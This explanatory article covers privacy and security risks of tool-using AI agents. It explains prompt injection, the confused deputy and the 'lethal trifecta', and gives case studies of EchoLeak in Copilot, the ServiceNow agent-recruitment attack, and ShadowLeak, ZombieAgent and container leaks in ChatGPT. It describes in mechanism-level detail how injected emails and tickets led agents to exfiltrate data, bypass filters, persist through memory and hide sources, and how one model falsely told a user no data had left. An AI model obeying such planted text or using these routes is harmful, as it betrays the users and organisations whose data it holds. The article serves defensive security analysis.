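# Privacy and security risks of AI systems that act on their own and connect to other software

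## How AI systems come to hold and send private data

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, choosing its own actions and carrying them out through other software. To settle a customer's complaint, an agent may search a mailbox, look up an order, open web pages and send a message before anyone looks at the result. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents by their independent action and limited human oversight, and describes them as already widely used to produce software, conduct business and handle personal tasks. Agents' privacy and security risks arise because an agent needs private data to be useful and usually also has ways of passing that data on.

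Such an agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. On its own, the model can only produce text, so developers give it tools, which are outside functions it can call, such as those for searching mail, opening a page or running code. The model writes the call, ordinary software executes it, and the result returns to the model as text. Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a model limited to text may produce misinformation or unsafe content, but when the same model has access to files, email and databases, its faulty text can cause actions in the outside world.

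### One request, three systems

Suppose a user types "reply to the client about the invoice".

A model without tools has only what the user supplies. Its context, the text it works from when producing its next output, holds some standing instructions, the request, and whatever the user pastes in, such as a client's email and the amount due. If the model drafts a reply to the client, the user copies it into a mail program, checks the address and sends it. But the pasted text has already left the user's computer for the servers of the provider, the company that runs the AI system. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, list five kinds of privacy incident involving language models, including the exposure of chats through a compromised provider or through consent that users did not understand.

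An assistant that can read mail fetches the correspondence itself. The user first gives it access to the mailbox through a connector, a ready-made link between an AI system and an account or service such as Gmail or a customer database. The mail service then issues an access token, a digital key that lets software use the account without the password. When the user makes a request, the model writes a search query, the connector runs it, and the matching messages enter the context without the user selecting any of them individually. These might include the relevant thread, but also a colleague's note that the client is short of cash, an invoice to a different client, and a message from a stranger.

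When an AI system drafts a message for a user to review, the user can catch private details before it is sent. But information in the system's context may also leave by other routes. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool able to request a web address, even to load an image, can pass information to an outside server. A system meant only to read data may therefore be able to send it.

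An agent that can read, decide and send may email a reply before the user sees anything. For example, it might read an email thread, find that a client disputes a charge, look up the order in the customer database, open the contract in a file store, work out a corrected amount and email the client. Each result enters the agent's context and shapes its next search, so nobody knows in advance which documents it will access, as *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes of agents in general. The data can go to the client, to everyone copied on the thread, or to any other address the mail tool accepts. It can also go to the services the agent consults, because a search query sends its text to whoever runs the search engine.

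The data may also remain after the task ends. Natanzi and Tang list the context, logs, stored memories and tool outputs as places from which data can leak, each needing its own protection. For example, restricting who can retrieve a document does not protect a secret that someone has already written into the system's instructions.

When an AI system sends messages instead of only drafting them, there is also one less chance to correct mistakes. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, note that a filter can stop a harmful sentence but cannot undo an email that has been sent. They report that when an agent has a reasonable plan but fails to carry it out, the most common failure is a wrong detail in a tool call, such as the wrong recipient for an email.

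The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, has made systems like this one easier to assemble. It is a commonly used standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data sources. The mail tool, database link and file store in the invoice example could come from three suppliers, none of which planned for its product to be used with the other two.

### Leaks, misuse and contextual integrity

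A leak occurs when data reaches someone who should not have it. If the agent's reply to the client quotes the colleague's note about the client's cash problems, that is a leak, even though no attacker was involved. Misuse occurs when someone who already has access to data uses it for another purpose. For example, even if the reply leaks nothing, the provider might later use the same thread to choose advertisements for the user.

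Security specialists use "exfiltration" only for the unauthorised transfer of data to an outsider. Li and colleagues distinguish it from unintended exposure, in which an agent puts sensitive information into an output, a log or a tool call without an adversary prompting it. The distinction matters for defence because a filter that looks for attacks will not flag an honest request, even if the agent reveals sensitive information in its answer.

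The theory of contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, covers both leaks and misuse. Under this theory, privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. *Privacy Conductor* lists the five elements that describe a flow: the person the data concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle" (the terms on which the information is shared). The colleague's note concerns the client, goes from one employee to another, contains financial information, and is shared on the understanding that it stays inside the firm. Sending it to an outsider would break that norm. Using the note to sell advertising would break the understanding on which the colleague wrote it, even if nobody outside the provider reads it.

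The approach explains why labelling data "private" or "public" does little to determine whether sharing it is appropriate. *Say Something Else* (2026) gives the example of a detail that is fine to tell a close friend, is risky to disclose to a manager and does not belong in a conversation about housing. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) extends this to AI systems with lasting memory, arguing that even when access to information is legitimate, one must also ask whether the information later moved from one setting to another.

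*PrivacyFlow* (2026) identifies three typical ways an agent can violate privacy, any of which could happen in the invoice reply. The agent might attach the client's whole payment history when one figure would do. It might use "reply all" on a thread that includes a subcontractor. Or it might leave out the sensitive fact but still let the client work it out, for instance by explaining that the firm now asks "customers in your position" to pay in advance. Data minimisation, the rule of collecting, using or passing on only the personal data a task needs, directly addresses the oversized attachment. It helps less with the hint, because every word may seem necessary.

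Researchers disagree about whether contextual integrity is enough for agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an agent may turn a single instruction into actions across several services, and that the relevant norms may be hard to identify beforehand. Some researchers would discard the theory, arguing that no settled norms yet exist for such systems, while others would revise or supplement it. Gardhouse and colleagues see a similar problem in law and argue that the European Union's AI Act does not adequately address agents that operate across personal and professional settings. The invoice example is relatively easy because businesses have long-standing expectations about what goes into a letter to a client. There are far fewer established expectations for an assistant that uses someone's medical appointments to reschedule a meeting.

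### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text, placed in material an AI system reads, that the system follows as if it were an instruction from its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to social engineering, which manipulates people into giving away secrets, and stresses that the misleading text comes from a third party. Jailbreaking, by contrast, usually means inducing a model to break its safety rules. In a prompt injection attack on a connected mailbox, the user is the victim and may have asked only for a summary.

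The weakness arises because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched emails as a single sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A database engine treats commands and stored values differently, so a programmer can guarantee that an input is never run as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, so a programmer has no such guarantee.

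Developers label parts of the context as the user's words or a tool's output, and train models to give the user's words more weight. Measurements suggest that these labels don't work reliably. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data. Neither better prompts nor further training produced a model that separated the two reliably and remained highly useful.

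Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the cause inside newer models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to estimate which speaker the model takes each piece of text to come from. They then changed the speaker labels on a short conversation about gardening. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the probes gave an average probability of 85% that the model took them as its reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when every line was labeled as the user's. Style therefore affected the probes' estimates more than the labels did. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most.

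In the same work, agents had to summarise a web page containing a plain injected command. The attack succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one, against which it succeeded 26% of the time. Attacks that exploited the confusion between speakers succeeded 56 to 70% of the time. A low failure rate on familiar attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

Some researchers are trying to build the missing boundary between data and instructions into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the numerical representation of every token that counts as data, so that the model receives data and instructions in different forms from its first layer onward. Models with this change separated the two better, without special safety training. This is progress on the cause of the problem, but it does not yet guarantee separation as a database can.

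### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for part of this problem decades earlier. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing information.

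Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It held one permission from the company and another from the user who ran it, but could not specify which one it was using. A program becomes a confused deputy when someone with less authority gets it to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. An agent reading a stranger's email closely fits this description because it holds the user's access token and the stranger supplies the text.

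Hardy's solution was to combine a file's name and the permission to write to it in a single object. Users would pass the compiler such an object for the debugging output, and could not pass on a permission they lacked. David C argues that no comparable fix exists for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable", and that designers should limit the damage instead. He recommends that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party.

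Under this rule, the agent in the invoice example would drop to the client's privileges when it opened the client's email. It could then no longer consult the customer database or the contract, and it needs both to answer. A designer can divide the work, or let the agent keep its access and accept some risk. David C advises that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

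### The lethal trifecta and a count of routes

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a set of three conditions that users can check for without knowing a model's internals: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. When a system meets all three, an outsider can plant text that causes the system to fetch private data and send it out. Removing any one of the conditions prevents this attack.

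An AI system with access to a mailbox can read both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can send email to it. If the system can also send messages, it has all three elements an attacker needs to steal data. Willison's example from 2025 is an MCP tool for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. That single tool could read public comments, open private code and publish changes. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, relied on the same three elements. Willison reports that suppliers promptly fixed almost all the flaws that researchers found in individual products, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. That fix is not available when users combine tools from several suppliers, because nobody is responsible for the combination.

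OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) divides the same structure into a "source", through which an attacker influences the system, and a "sink", an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong setting.

Connecting one more service to an agent can add several routes by which data can leave. A readable source here means any store from which the agent can take data, which is broader than OpenAI's meaning, and an outbound channel is any means of sending data out. With m readable sources and n outbound channels, there are at most m × n routes from a source to a channel. An agent that can read a mailbox, a file store, a customer database and a chat archive, and can send email, post chat messages and request web addresses, has 4 × 3 = 12 possible routes. If the user connects a calendar, from which the agent can read appointments and through which it can send invitations,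 the count rises to 5 × 4 = 20. Of the eight new routes, three carry calendar data through the old channels, four carry data from the old sources through invitations, and one carries calendar data through invitations.

The product is an upper bound because permissions can remove routes. With a read-only calendar the total is 5 × 3 = 15, and a rule that customer records may leave only by email removes two more. The number also doesn't measure risk. A single route from a mailbox to an arbitrary address may expose years of correspondence, while a route from a folder of published brochures to the web exposes nothing private. The count does show that a person who approves connectors one at a time is also approving new exits for data connected earlier, which a consent screen about the calendar may not mention.

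The trifecta describes attacks, so it leaves out much of what can go wrong. The reply that quotes a colleague's private note requires private data and an outbound channel, but no hostile text. A provider may be able to misuse data without an outbound channel.

### Access, autonomy and capability

Three properties of a system affect these risks and can vary separately. Access is what the system can reach, autonomy is how much it does without a person approving each action, and capability is how well it carries out a long task.

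Access and autonomy are the easier pair to control. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by OWASP, a non-profit that issues software security guidance, describes an assistant meant only to summarise incoming mail. Its developer has chosen a mail extension that can also send, and a malicious email leads the assistant to search the inbox and forward what it finds. OWASP suggests using an extension that can only read mail, using an access token with read-only scope, or having a person review each message and press "send". The first two limit access, following the rule of least privilege, which is that software should have only the access its task requires, and the third limits autonomy.

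Least privilege offers less protection with the invoice agent, because sending mail is part of its task. A developer could still limit the agent to emailing people already on the thread and using one client's records. Beyond that, either a person reads every reply before it is sent, which gives up some of the time saved, or the agent sends replies that no one has checked.

Capability has a less predictable effect. OpenAI reports that smarter models have become less vulnerable to crude injected commands, and that attackers have responded with more elaborate deception. Skill at a task is also a poor guide to discretion. Usual benchmarks record whether an agent finishes the job. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests agents that operate ordinary applications, also scores whether the information they disclose along the way is appropriate. An agent can finish the job and still disclose too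 much.

An AI system that is better at searching can expose people even if it has access to the same data as before. Mireshghallah and Li give an example in which ChatGPT's deep research feature, which gathers material from many web pages, found the name of a person's cat in a comment in a public page's code. Few people would have read the code to find the name, and pets' names are often answers to password-recovery questions.

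## Workplace assistants: Microsoft 365 Copilot and ServiceNow

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could use Copilot to steal a company's internal data by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

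Copilot had very little autonomy in this case. It answered employees' questions, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that it could not send email on its own. Copilot was dangerous because it could read a stranger's message and the company's files together, and because its answers appeared in software that loaded images automatically.

### How a stranger's email and internal files met

Copilot relies on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for material relevant to a question and adds it to the model's context before the model answers. According to Aim Labs' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), that search covered the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. Only employees could use Copilot, but an outsider could add text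 to the mailbox it searched by emailing an employee.

The email had no effect until a search retrieved it. Many retrieval systems represent each passage as a point in a mathematical space, where passages about similar subjects lie close together, and return the passages nearest to the question. Aim Labs assumed Copilot's search worked similarly, though it did not know the details. An email about one subject would match few questions, so the researchers wrote theirs to cover many routine workplace topics. In their tests, Copilot retrieved it in response to a range of questions.

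Aim Labs called EchoLeak a "zero-click" flaw. The employee did not have to open the email, click on anything or ask about the message. Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss said in an interview for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that Copilot scanned emails in the background. But according to the more technical accounts by Ravia and by Reddy and Gujral, the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. This requirement offers little protection to someone who uses Copilot every day.

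The same search brought internal files into the context. Copilot limits each user to files they already have permission to open, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains. EchoLeak did not need to break that limit, because the employee who asked the question was allowed to read the files. The permission check did not cover how an outsider's text then influenced what the model did with those files.

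According to Ravia, anything in the context could leak, including the earlier conversation, retrieved documents, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. A single answer could expose only what was in the context at that moment, which might be far less than everything the employee could open, but the attacker could have the model pick out the most sensitive part.

Aim Labs called this an "LLM scope violation", which it defines as an attacker's instructions in untrusted input making a language model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, in which Copilot plays the same role as the compiler in Hardy's example.

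Ravia accepts that EchoLeak is also a prompt injection, but argues that defenders need narrower categories. He draws a comparison with buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data than a region of memory can hold. Once engineers had identified the kind that affects a region called the stack, they could build a specific defence against it. In EchoLeak, the warning sign was that an email from outside the company referred to information not in the email. A detector could look for that sign even when the email contained nothing that looked like a command to an AI system. Aim Security sold this kind of protection, so it had a commercial interest in the new category, but the distinction is still useful.

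### The way out

The employee's browser automatically requested any image in Copilot's answer. If the email's instructions led the model to put private data in an image's web address, the browser would send that data to an outside server as soon as it displayed the answer. The employee might see a broken image, or nothing unusual.

Microsoft had anticipated much of this and placed several protections in the way.

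The first was a classifier that screened incoming content for prompt injection before it reached the model. The researchers wrote their email as though to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI system, and the classifier did not flag it. Ordinary business emails are full of requests, so it is difficult to catch such a message without also blocking genuine ones. Ravia adds that developers need good collections of real attacks to train classifiers, and these are scarce.

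A filter then removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Copilot formatted its answers in Markdown, a simple notation with more than one way to write the same link, and the filter caught the common form but missed others. An attacker could use one of the missed forms to show the employee a link, but the employee would still have had to click it. The filter also missed images written in these forms, which allowed the attack to work without a click.

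The browser also enforced a content security policy, a list of sites from which a page may load material. This blocked images from an attacker's server. However, the list included many Microsoft services, and one that belonged to Teams would fetch an outside address on request. The browser could therefore contact this permitted service, which passed the request on to the attacker's server. The researchers had first found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the employee to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site.

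Finally, Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have led a careful employee to the strange email. The researchers found that text in the email could make Copilot leave it out of the citations.

These protections checked the wording of the email, how a link was written and the address of a server. None tracked whether outside text was causing data from an internal file to leave. Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot should use only internal sources unless a user explicitly asks it to include outside messages. An employee who asked about a client might then get an answer that ignored the client's latest email. They did not test the proposal, and their comparison of possible defences is theoretical. The proposal belongs to a wider group of designs that limit where data can flow, regardless of what text the model has processed.

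The count of routes from the previous section helps explain why one oversight mattered so much. With five readable stores and no outbound channel, there are 5 × 0 = 0 routes by which data can leave. Microsoft's filter and browser policy were supposed to keep the number of outbound channels at zero. Once one channel was open, data could leave from all five stores, even though nobody had changed Copilot's access to them.

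### The repair and the severity ratings

Aim Labs spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot before it reported the flaw. According to Goldman, Microsoft tried to fix it in April 2025 but found further problems in May. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers that month, and both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Aim had withheld its research until then, partly because it hoped other suppliers would check their own products.

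Gruss told Goldman that five months was at the very high end for a repair of this kind. He said it took so long partly because the problem was new, and Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the flaw to them. Customers did not have to install anything to get the fix. Ravia knew of no setting that administrators could have used to prevent the attack before then.

Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or "high". GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, includes the judgments behind both ratings. Both judged that an attack would be easy to carry out over a network and would require neither an account nor any action by the user, so both scored it 3.9 for ease of exploitation. They also agreed that an attack could seriously compromise confidential data.

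The difference lies in the estimate of harm. Microsoft gave impact a score of 4.7 and judged that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component to resources under separate control. The scoring formula adds the two scores and, when damage spreads in this way, multiplies the sum by 1.08:

(3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 ≈ 9.3

The database judged that the damage stayed within a single system and did not count Microsoft's small additional effect on the integrity of data:

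3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

The gap therefore depends largely on whether Copilot and the company data it reads count as one system or two. Either answer is defensible, because the scoring rules predate assistants that read data from across a whole organisation.

No one is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer. Microsoft told Goldman that customers were unaffected, Aim Labs knew of no victims, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 14 June. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first "real-world" exploit of its type, but the evidence is a demonstration by researchers that data could leave Copilot, a commercial product.

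The repair also left the underlying design largely unchanged. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Gruss also blamed the lack of separation between instructions and data, and argued that a lasting fix would need either a redesign or mandatory controls around the model. Attackers could still use email, and researchers later used it against ChatGPT's connected apps.

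Two more flaws in Copilot's chat feature became public on 7 August 2025, less than two months after EchoLeak. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists one with a severity rating of 8.2 in *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) and the other with 6.5 in *CVE-2025-53774* (2025). Both entries classify the problem as command injection that could disclose information, but neither describes the mechanism, so it is unclear how closely either flaw resembled EchoLeak.

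### ServiceNow: one agent recruits another

ServiceNow sells cloud software that organisations use to handle support requests, personnel matters and customer records. Its AI product, Now Assist, includes agents with much more autonomy than Copilot had in the EchoLeak case. ServiceNow's *AI Agents FAQ & Troubleshooting* (2025) defines them as "autonomous systems" that gather data, make decisions and complete tasks a person would otherwise do.

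Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security company AppOmni, found in 2025 that an instruction in a support ticket could make one of these agents enlist another to disclose information. The weakness depended on a feature called agent discovery, which lets an agent that cannot finish a job find another that can. According to AppOmni, three default settings made this possible. Both language models that customers could choose as the default supported discovery. Agents that a customer deployed to the same chat assistant automatically joined the same team. Each agent became "discoverable" when the customer published it.

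Costello tested two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, which only an administrator could use. One read support tickets to categorise them, and the other could read, create and change records. He then set up an ordinary account that could create tickets but not read anyone else's, and used it to submit a ticket containing a hidden request for the contents of a restricted one.

When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the new ticket, the agent followed the request. It could not change records itself, so the system found the second agent, which opened the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the new one. The ordinary user owned the new ticket and could now read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test.

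The restricted ticket's access controls correctly blocked the ordinary user, but they did not stop the agents. Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who starts the interaction, unless the customer configures them otherwise, and in this test that person was an administrator. The system did not take into account that the person who wrote the hidden request had few privileges.

The case also shows a limit of the lethal trifecta as a checklist. Willison's third condition is a way to communicate externally, but Costello's attacker already had an account inside the system, so a text field in a ticket was enough to deliver the stolen data. An organisation using the checklist might reasonably but wrongly conclude that agents without email or web access are safe from data theft. In other tests, Costello used agents to send information out by email where the customer had enabled it,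 and to give an ordinary user an administrator's role. The role change is more serious than a single leak because the user could then read and change records directly.

Agent discovery undid much of the least-privilege restriction that came from dividing work between specialised agents. The categorising agent did not need to change records, and ServiceNow had not given it a tool for doing so, but discovery let it use the abilities of other agents on its team. In a team of 10 agents there are up to 10 × 9 = 90 combinations in which one agent enlists another, and an eleventh agent adds up to 20 more. An administrator who publishes a harmless-looking agent may therefore be giving it access to every powerful tool on the team.

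ServiceNow's documentation did not make this easy to see. *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*, a page from August 2025, explains that the software calls a discoverable agent when the agent matches "a user's utterance", which suggests that a person's request determines which agent runs. In Costello's test, the administrator's request was harmless, and text in the ticket caused the software to call the second agent.

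AppOmni says such attacks succeed only when tools run without a person's approval. It recommends requiring approval for any tool that changes records or sends email, and putting agents into separate teams with narrow tasks. It also warns against a setting that makes all of an agent's tools run autonomously. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists this setting as off by default. The risk from the three discovery defaults therefore depends on how each customer has configured its tools.

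There is no evidence that anyone used the method against a real organisation. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, classifies AppOmni's work as risk research and lists no known incidents for ServiceNow's agents. It also found no outside testing or audits of them, so the lack of reported incidents is only weak reassurance. Like Aim, AppOmni had a commercial interest, and it announced a monitoring product for Now Assist agents in November, the month the findings appeared in the press (AppOmni, 2025).

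### A fixed flaw and a retained feature

Microsoft treated EchoLeak as a vulnerability and fixed it for all customers. ServiceNow told Costello that its agents were behaving as intended. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow left agent discovery on, but it updated its documentation and, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, emailed customers about the risks, crediting Costello and AppOmni.

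AdExchanger's February 2026 article explains that decision in the reporter's words, without quoting the company. Specialised agents can each do one job properly and work together on larger ones, while a single agent that tries to do everything may do nothing well. Discovery lets the agents work together without a customer planning every combination in advance.

Costello replied that customers should have to switch the feature on. He told AdExchanger that the only real fix would be for a person to approve the agents' actions, and acknowledged that this would undercut the automation customers are paying for. An opt-in setting would not protect customers who chose to use discovery, but somebody in the organisation would have made that choice, perhaps after reading about the risk.

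ServiceNow makes a persuasive case for letting agents cooperate, but a weaker one for automatically grouping every agent on an assistant into one team. Administrators could get most of the benefit by choosing which agents work together, although this would take time and some customers would choose poorly. At present, customers who never look at the settings get a single team by default, and AppOmni reports that users often do not realise their agents are grouped this way.

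ServiceNow responded differently when the same researchers found a flaw they called BodySnatcher, which let an attacker impersonate an account holder using only that person's email address. AdExchanger reports that the company quickly fixed it. No legitimate user needs to log in as somebody else, so ServiceNow could block this without removing anything customers needed. The same was broadly true of the route EchoLeak used to send data out, because Copilot's users wanted it to read their email and files but did not need it to load images from strangers' servers. The ticket attack, by contrast, sent data out through a tool for updating records, which is one of the main tasks customers use the agents for.

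Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, which protected even organisations that had never heard of it. When a supplier instead keeps a feature and documents the risk, each customer has to find the warning, understand its own configuration and change the settings. Customers with the fewest security staff are probably the least likely to do this.

AdExchanger's February 2026 report is the latest direct account of the discovery default, and there is no clear evidence that ServiceNow has changed it since. According to the company's October 2025 reference page, the default discovery setting in its chat assistant lets the software decide when to call on agents, and an administrator must choose "NEVER" to prevent this. More recent ServiceNow documents describe an expanding system. *Combined Now Assist AI Agents release notes for upgrades* describes a way to connect agents from outside the platform.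 *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default*, updated in June 2026, explains that installing a Now Assist product automatically turns on certain agents for new customers.

ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI Agents release notes* also list a kill switch for runaway agents among the additions to the 2026 release. By default it only issues a warning, and according to the reference page's settings, it triggers when agents run more than a set number of times on each of at least 25 records. This may catch an agent stuck in a loop, but it could miss an attack like Costello's, which needs to copy only one ticket.

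## ChatGPT's connected apps

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT can search the web, run code, remember facts about its user, and read email and files stored with other companies. OpenAI first called its links to outside services "connectors". It took them out of beta testing in December 2025 and now calls them "apps", according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. The apps include Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, Teams and GitHub.

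The flaws that researchers found in ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026 involved several of its features. A Gmail connection gave ChatGPT access to both private data and messages from strangers. Attackers could extract data through either browsing or code execution, and memory could keep their instructions in effect after the conversation ended.

### ShadowLeak: a leak from OpenAI's servers

In Deep Research, a mode OpenAI launched in February 2025, ChatGPT reads websites and documents for 5 to 30 minutes before writing a report. Users can also let it read their own accounts. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes what happened when researchers gave it access to a Gmail account and the web at the same time.

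Researchers sent an email containing instructions that a human reader would not notice to an account connected to ChatGPT. When the user asked the agent to research that day's emails, it read the instructions, found an employee's name and address in another email, and sent them to the researchers' server by including them in a URL it opened. As with EchoLeak, an ordinary request from the user was enough to trigger the attack.

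In EchoLeak, the employee's browser sent the data out, so the employer's network could in principle record or block the request. Deep Research instead opened the address from OpenAI's servers. Radware's security advisory *ShadowLeak* (September 2025) explains that the customer's web filters and monitoring did not detect the transfer because the data never crossed the customer's network. Radware also found that the agent could open addresses on almost any site, whereas ChatGPT displayed images only from a limited set of sites.

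The agent refused the researchers' first, blunt requests. A simple version of the attack later worked about half the time, and a refined version worked in every repeated test. Much of the refinement was making the request look like urgent office work. An attacker could test wording the same way on their own account and email a victim only once it worked reliably.

An attacker could use this route to steal anything the agent could find in the mailbox. Radware argues that the same weakness affected every other service connected to Deep Research, including through shared files, calendar invitations and GitHub comments. That is plausible, because outsiders can place text in all of these, but Radware demonstrated the attack only with Gmail.

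Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it by early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that after the fix, ChatGPT could open a web address only as it had received it, with nothing added. Radware names no victims, but a victim would have been unlikely to notice the theft.

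### ZombieAgent: around the repair and into memory

Zvika Babo, one of the same researchers, reported a way around this fix on 26 September 2025. OpenAI's rule stopped ChatGPT from writing private data into a web address, but ChatGPT could still choose which unaltered addresses to open. Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows that these choices could carry data. If an agent can visit one of two pages, its choice can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question to whoever runs the pages, and a long series of choices can reveal much more.

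The basic attack again needed a connected Gmail account and an ordinary request about mail. Radware says an attacker could also take the user's chat history, stored memories and data from other connected services.

ChatGPT's memory, which is on by default, keeps information about a user for later conversations. OpenAI had already seen a danger in combining memory with connected accounts. Once ChatGPT had used a connector, it could not use memory in the same chat, and it would not open an attacker's web address stored in memory. But Babo found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector.

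This allowed an attack to persist after the user shared a file containing hidden instructions with ChatGPT just once. ChatGPT saved the instructions as memories, and in Radware's demonstration it then read an email from the attacker before answering each new message, even in a new chat. Closing the conversation or deleting the file would not have removed the saved instructions.

If an attacker's access persists, they get whatever the user later tells ChatGPT, in addition to the data the agent could reach on the day of the attack. Tampering with memory can also cause harm without leaking data. Radware altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports that attackers could extract private information from users' ChatGPT memories and chat history.

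Radware also showed how the attack could spread. ChatGPT sent out email addresses it found in the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server could then send the same malicious email to those addresses.

OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the first report and the same month connectors left beta. TechRadar notes that Radware did not explain how the fix worked. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, states that thefts "had already occurred", but its summary is labelled as AI-generated. Radware's report describes only demonstrations, so there is no good evidence of a real victim.

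### Code execution and the "coerced insider"

When ChatGPT runs code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet, it uses a container, an environment that OpenAI isolates from other users and the internet. In 2026, researchers found two gaps in this isolation.

The first gap didn't require any connected app. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains that the containers could not open outside websites but could still look up their names, and those lookups could carry data out. The victim had to paste in a malicious prompt or use a malicious custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone else has configured. The attacker could then receive messages, the contents of uploaded files, or ChatGPT's conclusions.

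In one demonstration, a custom GPT acting as a doctor sent out a patient's name and its assessment of the patient's test results. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. According to Check Point, the model assumed that the container could not send data out. A user therefore cannot check for this kind of leak by asking the system.

OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used it maliciously.

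Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research published details of the second gap on 8 September 2026. Containers belonging to different accounts could not contact each other, but they all got software packages from the same internal service. A container could attach notes to those packages, and containers working for other accounts could read the notes. Check Point compared this to a "shared clipboard", according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

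According to IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, each container's credentials allowed it to change these notes as well as fetch packages. This broke the rule of least privilege, since a container that only needs to install software doesn't need to write to the store that supplies it.

eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) explains that an attacker could read a ChatGPT user's mail only after the user had pasted in a malicious prompt, opened a conversation the attacker had shared, or used a malicious custom GPT. After that, any ordinary message from the user was enough to trigger the attack. In the demonstration, ChatGPT answered the user's question while also reading the user's connected Gmail account and passing the results to the attacker's account through the package service.

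Check Point called the hijacked assistant a "coerced insider" because it used access that the victim had granted for legitimate reasons. Without connected apps, the attacker could get only what the victim shared in the chat. Each connected app also exposed whatever ChatGPT had permission to read there. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) reports that the victim did get one sign of this, a small "Talked to Gmail" label that appeared with the answer, but only after ChatGPT had read the mail.

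OpenAI responded by shutting down the package service involved. Security Arsenal, a security company, knew of no reported abuse when it wrote about the flaw. Check Point warns that other companies' assistants may have similar weaknesses, although its demonstration covered only ChatGPT.
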